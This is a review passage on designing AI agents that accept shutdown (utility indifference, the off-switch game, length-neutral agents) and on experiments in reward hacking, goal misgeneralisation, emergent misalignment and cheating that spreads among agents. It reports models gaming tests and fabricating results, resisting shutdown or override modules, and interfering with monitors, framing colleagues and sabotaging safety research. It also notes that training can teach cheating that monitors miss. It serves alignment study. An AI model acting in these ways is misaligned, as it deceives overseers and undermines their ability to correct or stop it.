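1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
2. not try to manipulate or deceive them
3. tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least tell the programmers
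4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds

A system that can think of ways to keep its button from working needs some reason not to use them.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that had no reason to look for ways to avoid shutdown, had no wish to get its own button pressed, and otherwise did its normal work. They didn't want to make it accept shutdown through penalties for deception and for blocking the button, since the agent would look for whatever the penalties didn't cover. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

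### Paying the agent to be switched off

The machine in the earlier example has a 10-point task, a 30% chance of being switched off, and an off switch it can disable at a loss of 1 point. Its developers could award it points for shutting down when somebody presses the switch.

If they award 4 points, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Disabling it is still worth 9, so the machine disables it. If they award 20, the machine scores higher when somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues point out that such a machine, if it couldn't reach the button itself, might do something harmful to make people press it.

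Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building an AI whose final goal is to be shut down. It cannot press its own off button, so it does useful work in order to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this worry is less serious than it looks.

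An award of exactly 10 points would remove both motives in the example, but the right figure changes with the machine's prospects. A machine that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has much more to lose. Utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues adapted from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), adjusts the award as those prospects change.

Let $U_N$ be the utility function for normal work and $U_S$ the one for shutting down. The agent first takes an action $a$, and then people decide whether to press the button. If they don't press it, the agent's utility is $U_N$. If they do, its utility is $U_S + f(a)$, where

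$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a]$

The first term gives the agent the utility it could have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so that the agent doesn't receive both. The agent therefore expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button.

In the example, shutting down is worth 0 in itself, so the compensation is 10. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10, and disabling it is worth only 9. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't give up anything, however little, to change the chance that somebody presses the button. It also shuts down properly after a press. By then it has already taken its first action and the compensation is fixed, so it can only do better by scoring well on $U_S$.

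### A switch with no reason to maintain it

Until somebody presses the button, this agent behaves exactly like a maximiser that is certain nobody will press it, so it has no reason to keep the button working.

Soares and colleagues imagine the agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose software that halts the machinery on command takes slightly longer to write, which lowers the project's value from 10 to 9.9. If somebody presses the button and the machinery keeps running, $U_S$ gives the agent −100.

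| | Machinery obeys | Machinery ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses ($U_N$) | 9.9 | 10 |
| Somebody presses ($U_S$) | 0 | −100 |
| Compensation ($f$) | 9.9 | 110 |
| Total if somebody presses | 9.9 | 10 |

The compensation grows to cover the penalty, even if the penalty is a million points, so the agent saves its 0.1 points and builds machinery that nobody can stop. The design therefore fails the fourth requirement. It also gives the agent no reason to repair a broken switch if the repair takes any effort.

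The agent may even have a reason to dismantle the switch. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, notes of a simple version of utility indifference that an AI might find another use for the switch's parts, and that a slight benefit would be enough. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a model in which a machine tries to serve a person whose wishes it has to learn.)

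The formula can also reward an agent for arranging its own shutdown. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the agent's shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so "what the agent could have expected if nobody had pressed" becomes 10. The agent would get 10 points for heads and 10 points in compensation for tails.

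The agent acts as if committing to press the button after bad luck would prevent the bad luck. With more at stake, an agent that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

Soares and colleagues thought they might be able to fix this flaw by changing how the agent reasons about what would have happened. They were less hopeful about fixing the neglected switch, because the compensation itself causes that problem. They say that Armstrong's own version avoids that failure, but that his agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and so can take bad gambles.

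### A machine that isn't sure what people want

The design in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) relies on the agent learning whether its work was any good when someone presses the button, which it would not learn under utility indifference. The agent's goal is to do what a person wants, but it is uncertain what that is.

Suppose a household robot is considering throwing out a box of old papers. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner would be glad to see them go, which is worth +10, and a 40% chance that they are irreplaceable, which makes throwing them out worth −20. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the owner decide whether to switch it off. If the owner knows what the papers are worth:

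- Throw them out: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Defer to the owner: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the owner stops the robot only when the plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never does worse by deferring to a person who always chooses correctly, and does strictly better if it is uncertain whether its plan is good or bad. Deferring wouldn't be best if switch-offs were random. If lightning stopped the robot 40% of the time, regardless of what the papers were worth, waiting would be worth 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

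Owners make mistakes, though. If this one makes the wrong choice one time in five, deferring is worth

$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0.2 \times (-20) = 3.2$

which is still the best option. But now suppose the robot is certain that the owner would be glad to see the papers go. Acting yields 10 and deferring only 8, because the owner will wrongly stop it one time in five. So the robot no longer defers. With this owner, it defers only while its confidence in the plan is between about 33% and 89%. Below that range it switches itself off, and above it the robot throws out the papers without asking.

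Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a machine should always defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the machine doubt everything, because a machine that is far more uncertain than the evidence warrants won't get much done. In their simulations, this excess uncertainty reduced performance more when the machine had more actions to choose from.

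Later work also emphasizes uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is fallible, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what the person wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that a single precise utility function is an unrealistic description of anyone's preferences. An AI that had to describe people this way would leave out the cases where they can't rank the options themselves.

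### When the machine stops asking

The robot could also find out what the papers are worth by reading them. Suppose it stops its owner from switching it off, reads the papers, and learns their worth for certain. It then throws them out only if that is the right thing to do, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 3.2 for deferring to the fallible owner. The robot should therefore resist and read, unless doing so loses it more than 2.8 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of their model, in which the person at the switch is the robot's only source of information.

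Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. An uncertain AI lets people switch it off because they know something it doesn't. But it would do even better to learn what they know by observing them, and once it had learned all it could, it would have no further reason to defer.

If the machine has learned correctly, this may be fine, since it will do what people want without asking. The danger is that it will be uncertain about the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute between MIRI and Stuart Russell's research group, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. If people object to the paperclips, the AI can learn from them only which colour they prefer.

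Soares and colleagues had made the same point with an AI that maximises people's inner satisfaction. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Researchers wanted an off switch partly as insurance against this kind of mistake in how a machine learns what people want.

Carey shows that a small coding mistake can leave a machine with no reason to shut down when a person tells it to. In his example, a safe action is worth 1, shutting down is worth 0, and a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. One machine in ten has a plus sign in its code where there should be a minus, and it calculates the −50 as +54. This machine is uncertain only about whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so nothing the person says can make it prefer the safe action or shutting down.

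The disaster happens in 10% × 50% = 5% of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5 points. Since no run can score more than 2 points, the person would be better off without the machine. If the machine has a hard-coded override that always shuts it down on command, the person can order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys. That is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 points. But a faulty machine that knows about the override will try to avoid situations where anyone can use it.

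Testing a machine's understanding of people before letting it act independently may not help. Carey considers a machine that follows orders for a trial period and becomes independent only if it has predicted those orders accurately. If a bug makes it treat a good action and a bad one as the same, it will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then take the bad action every time. He prefers a small shutdown module that is simple enough for programmers to verify and works even when much of the other code is wrong. The machine would need a slight motive to keep the module, and he thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system.

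The off-switch result also assumes that the machine values free information. A maximiser that expects to learn rationally values it, because it can always ignore what it learns. An agent with another decision rule, such as one that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, may sometimes prefer not to find out. The result also requires the machine to believe that the person's choice reveals what they want. If the household robot thought its owner chose wrongly more than about 43% of the time, it would switch itself off instead of asking.

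### Agents that don't care how long they run

Thornley's way round his own theorems is an agent that doesn't rank every pair of futures. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to satisfy his condition, in which a history is everything that happens until the agent shuts down:

- The agent has no preference between any two histories of different length.
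- It has preferences between many pairs of histories of the same length.

One design defines an agent's preferences by its behaviour. The agent prefers one history to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. To have no preference about how long its history lasts, the agent should pick a length at random and then do as well as it can within that length.

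Real agents can rarely choose their lifespan outright, but they may be able to change the odds. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, an agent of this kind picks option X over option Y whenever

$\sum_l u(X \mid l) > \sum_l u(Y \mid l)$

Here $u(X \mid l)$ is the agent's expected utility from X if it shuts down after length $l$, and both options leave the same lengths possible. The formula leaves out the probability of each length. The agent acts as if it couldn't influence when it will shut down, much as you might plan your life if you were certain you couldn't affect your chance of dying at any moment.

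Suppose an AI is summarising a legal case. It has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, in which case its work will score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, in which case it will score 9. It could take time away from the summary to write a script that cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 25%, but its work would then score only 1 if the shutdown came early or 7 if it came late.

- A maximiser writes the script, because 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.5 is more than 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.1.
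- A length-neutral agent doesn't, because 1 + 7 = 8 is less than 3 + 9 = 12.

Cullen and colleagues trained such agents in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. Each board has a button that delays shutdown. On one board, the agent normally has two moves, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it presses the button, it gets a third move and can reach a coin worth 4 instead.

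The agent plays the same board 32 times in a row and can't remember its earlier runs. Its reward for a coin of value $c$ is

$\lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k} \times \dfrac{c}{m}$

where $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of that length, $i$ is the number of the current run, $a$ is how often it has already chosen this length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. Dividing by $m$ makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding at first. If the agent chose the long run the first time, choosing it again earns about 0.95, while switching to the short run earns about 1.05. It would do best to even out its choices, but it can't remember them, so it learns to choose at random.

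Two measures, which Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, had introduced with simpler agents, show how well this works. Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is:

$\text{neutrality} = -\sum_l \Pr(l)\,\log_2 \Pr(l)$

With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that always makes the same choice scores 0. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

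$\text{usefulness} = \sum_l \Pr(l)\,\dfrac{E(\text{coins} \mid l)}{\max E(\text{coins} \mid l)}$

Cullen and colleagues tested their agents on 200 boards that the agents had never seen, using two standard learning algorithms called PPO and A2C.

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, length-neutral reward | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
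| A2C, length-neutral reward | 0.74 | 0.77 |

An agent that chose one of two lengths about 79% of the time would score 0.75 for neutrality, so these agents were far from perfectly neutral. To the researchers' surprise, they were more useful than the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training boards, but some randomness probably kept the others from fitting those boards too closely.

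An October 2026 update to *Towards shutdownable agents* corrected the paper's results for language models. In the first version, a small model seemed to choose between lengths almost perfectly at random. The update attributed this partly to the order in which the prompts listed the options. The researchers shuffled the options in new experiments with four larger models. With the length-neutral reward, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on neutrality, compared with at most 0.06 for the ordinary reward, and all of them were almost perfectly useful.

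They then gave the models 500 problems like the legal summary, in which a model could sacrifice quality for a better chance of running longer. Training had included no problems of this kind. These are the shares of answers in which the model made the sacrifice:

| Model | Ordinary reward | Length-neutral reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% |
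| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% |

The training moved every model in the right direction, but each one still paid for extra time in at least about two thirds of its answers. Greater randomness alone does not seem to explain the change, at least in Qwen3-14B. When the gain from running longer was small, that model paid in only 45% of its answers, compared with 71% under the ordinary reward, and randomness should have pushed it towards 50%, not below it. The models only chose between written options, and nobody has shown that an agent trained this way would leave a real off switch alone.

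### The benefits of having more time

Thorstad objects that an agent with no preference about how long it runs will miss out on benefits that take time. He compares its reasoning to the argument that you shouldn't pay your taxes because you will either go to jail or not, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. The agent likewise does its best within each possible running time but ignores that it could make a longer one more likely.

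On the board with coins worth 2 and 4, an ordinary agent presses the button every time and collects 4. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 3 on average. If the second coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral one would average 51. Both agents would score a perfect 1 on usefulness in either case, because the measure compares what an agent collects only with the most it could have collected in the time it chose. Thorstad notes that the neutral agent's loss has no upper limit. He calls it a high safety tax, meaning performance given up for safety, and doubts that anyone should accept it before there is better evidence that agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe.

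Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They didn't use that measure because an agent could score well on it only by preferring longer runs, and they think agents with that preference are liable to resist shutdown.

The loss may be smaller in practice than on these boards. A person can always give the agent more time, and the agent will use that time well. It also prepares for a long run in case it gets one. But it won't sacrifice quality to get more time for itself, which in the legal example would forgo 0.4 points. Thornley argues that such agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, but Cullen and colleagues have yet to test this.

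Neutrality may also bring back the problem of an agent neglecting its shutdown button. If repairing a broken button takes effort and only affects when the agent shuts down, a neutral agent has no reason to repair it. Developers could reward repairs for their own sake, since the condition allows any preference between histories of the same length. But then they would need to specify what counts as a repair, and the agent would need to learn it.

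### Putting obedience above the task

Some newer proposals rank shutdown above everything else. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts with an agent that can permanently rewire its own reward to more than twice the best it could otherwise get. It proves that no single reward can make an agent that maximises it meet all the conditions of Soares and colleagues in every such situation. It therefore proposes several separate rewards in a strict order, so that the agent compares its plans on safety first and considers the task only when plans tie on safety.

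Ranking the aversion to tampering above every task would answer Thornley's worry that a trained aversion might be too weak, since no task could outweigh it. But Soares and colleagues had warned against having an agent preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs". The agent might use vast resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down, like the paperclip maker that keeps recounting its million paperclips.

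*Towards shutdownable agents* describes a method Hudson proposed in 2025 that changes what the agent experiences in training. The agent learns to plan as if it could reject any shutdown request at no cost, but to accept a request when one arrives. It therefore has no reason to spend effort on preventing requests. Like an agent with utility indifference, it is safe because its planning ignores a fact about its future, in this case that it will accept shutdown requests.

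*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) alters the internal activity of a very small language model so that it chooses "STOP" over "KEEP" in invented shutdown scenarios. It tries to leave the model's other answers unchanged, and doesn't try to give the model a different goal. The paper treats "KEEP" only as a kind of response, and says that it doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive.

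### What the designs assume about the agent

Utility indifference assumes that developers can write down two utility functions and build an agent that maximises their chosen combination of the two. Nobody can do this with a large neural network. Even the function for shutting down would be hard to write. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, and taking the building down safely might require the agent to keep running for days.

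The off-switch game assumes that the machine already has the goal of serving the person, that the possible wants it considers include what the person does want, and that the person is a good enough judge to be worth asking. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to defer to people, however uncertain it is about what they want. The design is therefore most useful when developers have got the machine's basic motive right and left it only the details to learn.

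Length-neutral agents can have terrible goals and still be safe to switch off, as long as they are neutral about when that happens, though they may do a lot of damage first. The design depends on training that makes the agent neutral and keeps it neutral in situations unlike any it has met. Cullen and colleagues concede that this could be as hard as giving the agent good goals. Thornley expects it to be easier, because neutrality is fairly simple to learn and developers can always see how long a run lasted, whereas they can't directly see whether an agent cares about people.

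## Experiments on systems that pursue the wrong objective

Researchers test what a trained system is pursuing by creating a situation in which the intended task and the rewarded behaviour differ, and seeing which one the system follows. No experiment covers the whole scenario of a superintelligence that pursues the wrong objective and resists correction, but some test single steps of it.

### High scores without the intended work

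In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race quickly and assumed the score would be a good enough guide, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. According to Google DeepMind (2020), the boat instead went round in circles and kept hitting the same targets.

This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. In 2001, Yudkowsky had also expected this sort of harmless laboratory mistake. The agent had no information about races, so it had no way to identify what its developers wanted.

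A language model can cheat on a task even when it can identify what its developers want. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, gives examples from tests of OpenAI's o3. One task was to write a fast program. o3 wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring system had already calculated and disabled part of the timing, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

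Advocates had said much the same in reply to Loosemore, arguing that a machine could understand what people meant and still do something else. The evidence is somewhat ambiguous, because on some other tasks o3 reliably judged that its shortcuts were what the user wanted, and METR thinks a model might treat a test as a game in which unconventional solutions are fair. But on one task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It also planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the instructions said the work would help scientists with real research, though it may have recognised that story as artificial.

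How often o3 cheated varied so much between tasks that a single figure for a model's cheating rate means very little. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, and in every run on one task from another set, where the model could read the whole scoring program.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, none newer than 2025, on tasks they could finish honestly but that also offered shortcuts. One agent had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It worked out that the automatic check looked only for a model file and a report containing numbers, so it made up plausible numbers and left the model file empty. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

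DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 began as the same network, but V3 cheated in only 0.6% of runs. Developers then trained V3 mainly to imitate examples, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. R1-Zero's higher rate of cheating is what you would expect if reinforcement learning teaches models to cheat, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

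Thaman also made the tasks harder to exploit, for instance by putting the grader's files out of reach. This cut cheating from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the models solved just as many tasks. Patching worked well here, where the tester could see each exploit and nothing bad happened before it was fixed. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

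Difficulty also mattered in newer models. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and several Chinese models 20 programming tasks from large open-source projects such as Linux, after removing the real solutions from the test machine. Nearly every model still searched for a solution to copy, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui thinks they learned to do this in training environments that accidentally contained the answers. Because Gui picked tasks hard enough to provoke cheating, the experiment doesn't measure how common cheating is in ordinary work.

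### The coin at the end of the level

All these cases involved a poorly chosen measure of success, but goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the measure is right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with the game CoinRun. An agent trained to reach a coin kept running to the end of the level after researchers moved the coin, and it still dodged obstacles competently. The agent received 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward measured exactly what the researchers wanted.

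An agent that blunders about in a new situation has lost its abilities, and Langosco and colleagues wanted to separate that from having the wrong goal. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward and its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some other goal than like the output of a program with no goal. If τ is the record of what the agent did, the condition is

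$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$

where

$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$

is the probability of that record for an agent with a goal. The sum runs over possible reward functions R, and η is how plausible each one was beforehand. The other side, $p_{\text{dev}}$, is the same kind of average over programs that nobody has optimised for anything.

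Suppose the agent runs past a coin to the end of the level. Suppose also that an agent whose goal was to reach the end would do this 90% of the time, an agent whose goal was the coin 5% of the time, and a program without a goal 1% of the time. If the two goals were equally plausible beforehand, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is 47.5%, far above 1%, and the odds are 18 to 1 that the agent's goal is the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues calculated such probabilities only for a simple gridworld. In the video games they inferred the goal by watching the agent, so they could have misidentified it. For example, the agent might have been heading for the wall beside the coin, though further tests suggested that it had learned to move right.

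In another of their games, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. This was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training hadn't distinguished between the two.

A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it couldn't use the extra keys and collecting them delayed its reward. The agent had picked up this habit in training and kept it when it was no longer useful, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom expected machines to work out that resources were useful and gather them for that reason.

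Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned the right goal by continuing to learn on the changed levels, where it wasn't told which behaviour earned a reward.

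All three remedies expose the agent to some levels where the coin is not at the end. AI companies can do something similar whenever they know which two goals a model might confuse and can build a situation in which those goals call for different actions. But the most worrying possibility is a model that behaves well only while people can still correct it. To distinguish it from a model that would behave well regardless, companies would need a situation in which people really had lost control, or a simulation convincing enough that the model couldn't tell the difference.

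### Bad advice about cars

Training can also change far more than anyone intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that bad advice about health, law or car maintenance produced it more strongly than bad code did. When they asked a model trained on wrong advice about cars for ten ways to make money quickly, its list started with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

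To find out why training GPT-4o on bad advice had made it misaligned more broadly, researchers looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that had become stronger. One of these was normally most active on text quoting morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. Their explanation is that the network had already learned to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, and that training it on bad advice favoured the kind who would give such advice, so it took on the rest of that character's behaviour as well.

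Yudkowsky had argued that a machine would have no malice unless someone put it there. In a sense people did, by writing the villains that the network learned from. The result supports pessimists who say that developers can't predict what training will teach. It offers less support for the idea of an AI like the paperclip maker, which is indifferent to people and has one strange goal.

The damage was also easy to repair. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to make GPT-4o's answers almost entirely harmless again, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. Mixed training data had to be 75% insecure code to cause even mild misalignment, but 25% bad health advice was enough.

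The effect isn't universal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that, in two families of open models, training on insecure code produces the effect only in the versions specialised for programming. The effect is also hard to measure. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that reported rates depend on a small set of questions, the model that judges the answers, and the threshold researchers choose. They also warn that these tests can label a model misaligned when training has merely damaged it. Across eight models and 13 sets of training data, they found models with similar overall scores that misbehaved in very different ways.

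### From cheating to sabotage

Companies don't usually train their models on bad advice, but they do train them on programming tasks where cheating can be rewarded. In late 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on such tasks went on to do much worse things. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged research on AI safety, and pretended to share their developers' aims. If this happens generally, an ordinary flaw in training could produce the kind of AI that pessimists fear.

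Outsiders couldn't check the result directly because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models learned about the possible cheats either from their instructions, which also told them not to use them, or from about 70,000 invented documents. Most of them learned to cheat reliably. Broader misalignment was patchy, and these figures come from some of the worst cases:

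| Model and how it learned of the cheats | All tests combined | Interfering with a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 32B, instructions | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, instructions | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |

The last column comes from a test set in a fictional office, where an AI could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. A rate of 65% is alarming, but the same model scored 39% in a second run of the same test. Olmo 7B also became slightly more misaligned when the researchers trained it with the cheats disabled, so cheating may not explain all of its score.

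Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3, a larger open model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and misalignment rose as it learned to cheat. They then repeated the training with instructions that included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but ended up about as well behaved as models that had never cheated. Rule-breaking, rather than exploiting a faulty test, seems to have spread to other situations. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from this method in their own models, so it may not be reliable.

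Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same idea in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model came to endorse this view and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over several runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Developers who relied on the model's stated beliefs would have expected it to be less misaligned than the others.

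Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. It gave no malicious answers on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight. Cheating can therefore lead to worse behaviour, but whether it does depends on the model, the training method and even a sentence in the instructions.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model can also start cheating without further training, just by seeing another agent do it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, recording each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade the agent to bypass the tests and told it to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.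 Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it rigged its program to pass the faulty test.

Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of their earlier submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

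Cheating also began without an example to follow. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents given the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members without it cheated in 4 of 68.

Other models were also susceptible. The table gives the share of agents that cheated with different numbers of accepted cheats in the record:

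| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and mentions another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

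Agents may treat acceptance as permission. They often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying, and copying fell from 96% to 68% when they were told that an audit had reversed it. Vaid also looked inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, for a pattern of activity linked to being told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where working alone scored 0 and explicit permission scored 1, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The higher score for the accepted cheat fits the explanation, but the margins of error overlap.

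Agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that every honest solution failed, which would explain why cheats spread even after they were caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Warnings from honest teammates helped more if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, while 82% copied one the system had already accepted.

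Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that tested these agents one at a time would have missed most of this cheating. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every task was also a programming problem with one faulty test, so we don't know whether other kinds of bad behaviour spread as easily.

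### Better behaviour and lasting goals

Some newer models behave better. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. In one evaluation, according to OpenAI, the newer model caused unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely, 89% less often. This is not what you would expect if AI systems became more dangerous simply by becoming more capable.

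METR is cautious about improvements of this kind because punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. If training cut detected cheating from 90 runs in 1,000 to 5 but raised undetected cheating from 10 to 30, the measured rate would fall by 94% but the true rate by only 65%. When developers catch a model cheating, METR would rather they fix the scoring program than punish the model.

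In experiments, some models sometimes acted to keep working when people were about to stop or replace them, though clearer instructions removed much of this behavior. Thorstad points out that in the most thorough of these studies, continuing to work would have caused no significant harm, which makes the study weak evidence about how a model would act if its actions were leading to catastrophe.

The scenario also needs an AI that holds on to its goal, and the experiments provide little evidence of that. When Vaid's networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%, so the habit mostly disappeared when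 the conversation ended. Wang and colleagues' misaligned models were also easy to retrain, although they had no opportunity to interfere with the retraining.

Short tests are a poor way to look for long-term goals. Vaid's agents could take at most 20 actions each, such as reading a file or running the tests. A test like that can't distinguish an AI that plans to behave well until it becomes powerful from one with no plan, because both would pass.

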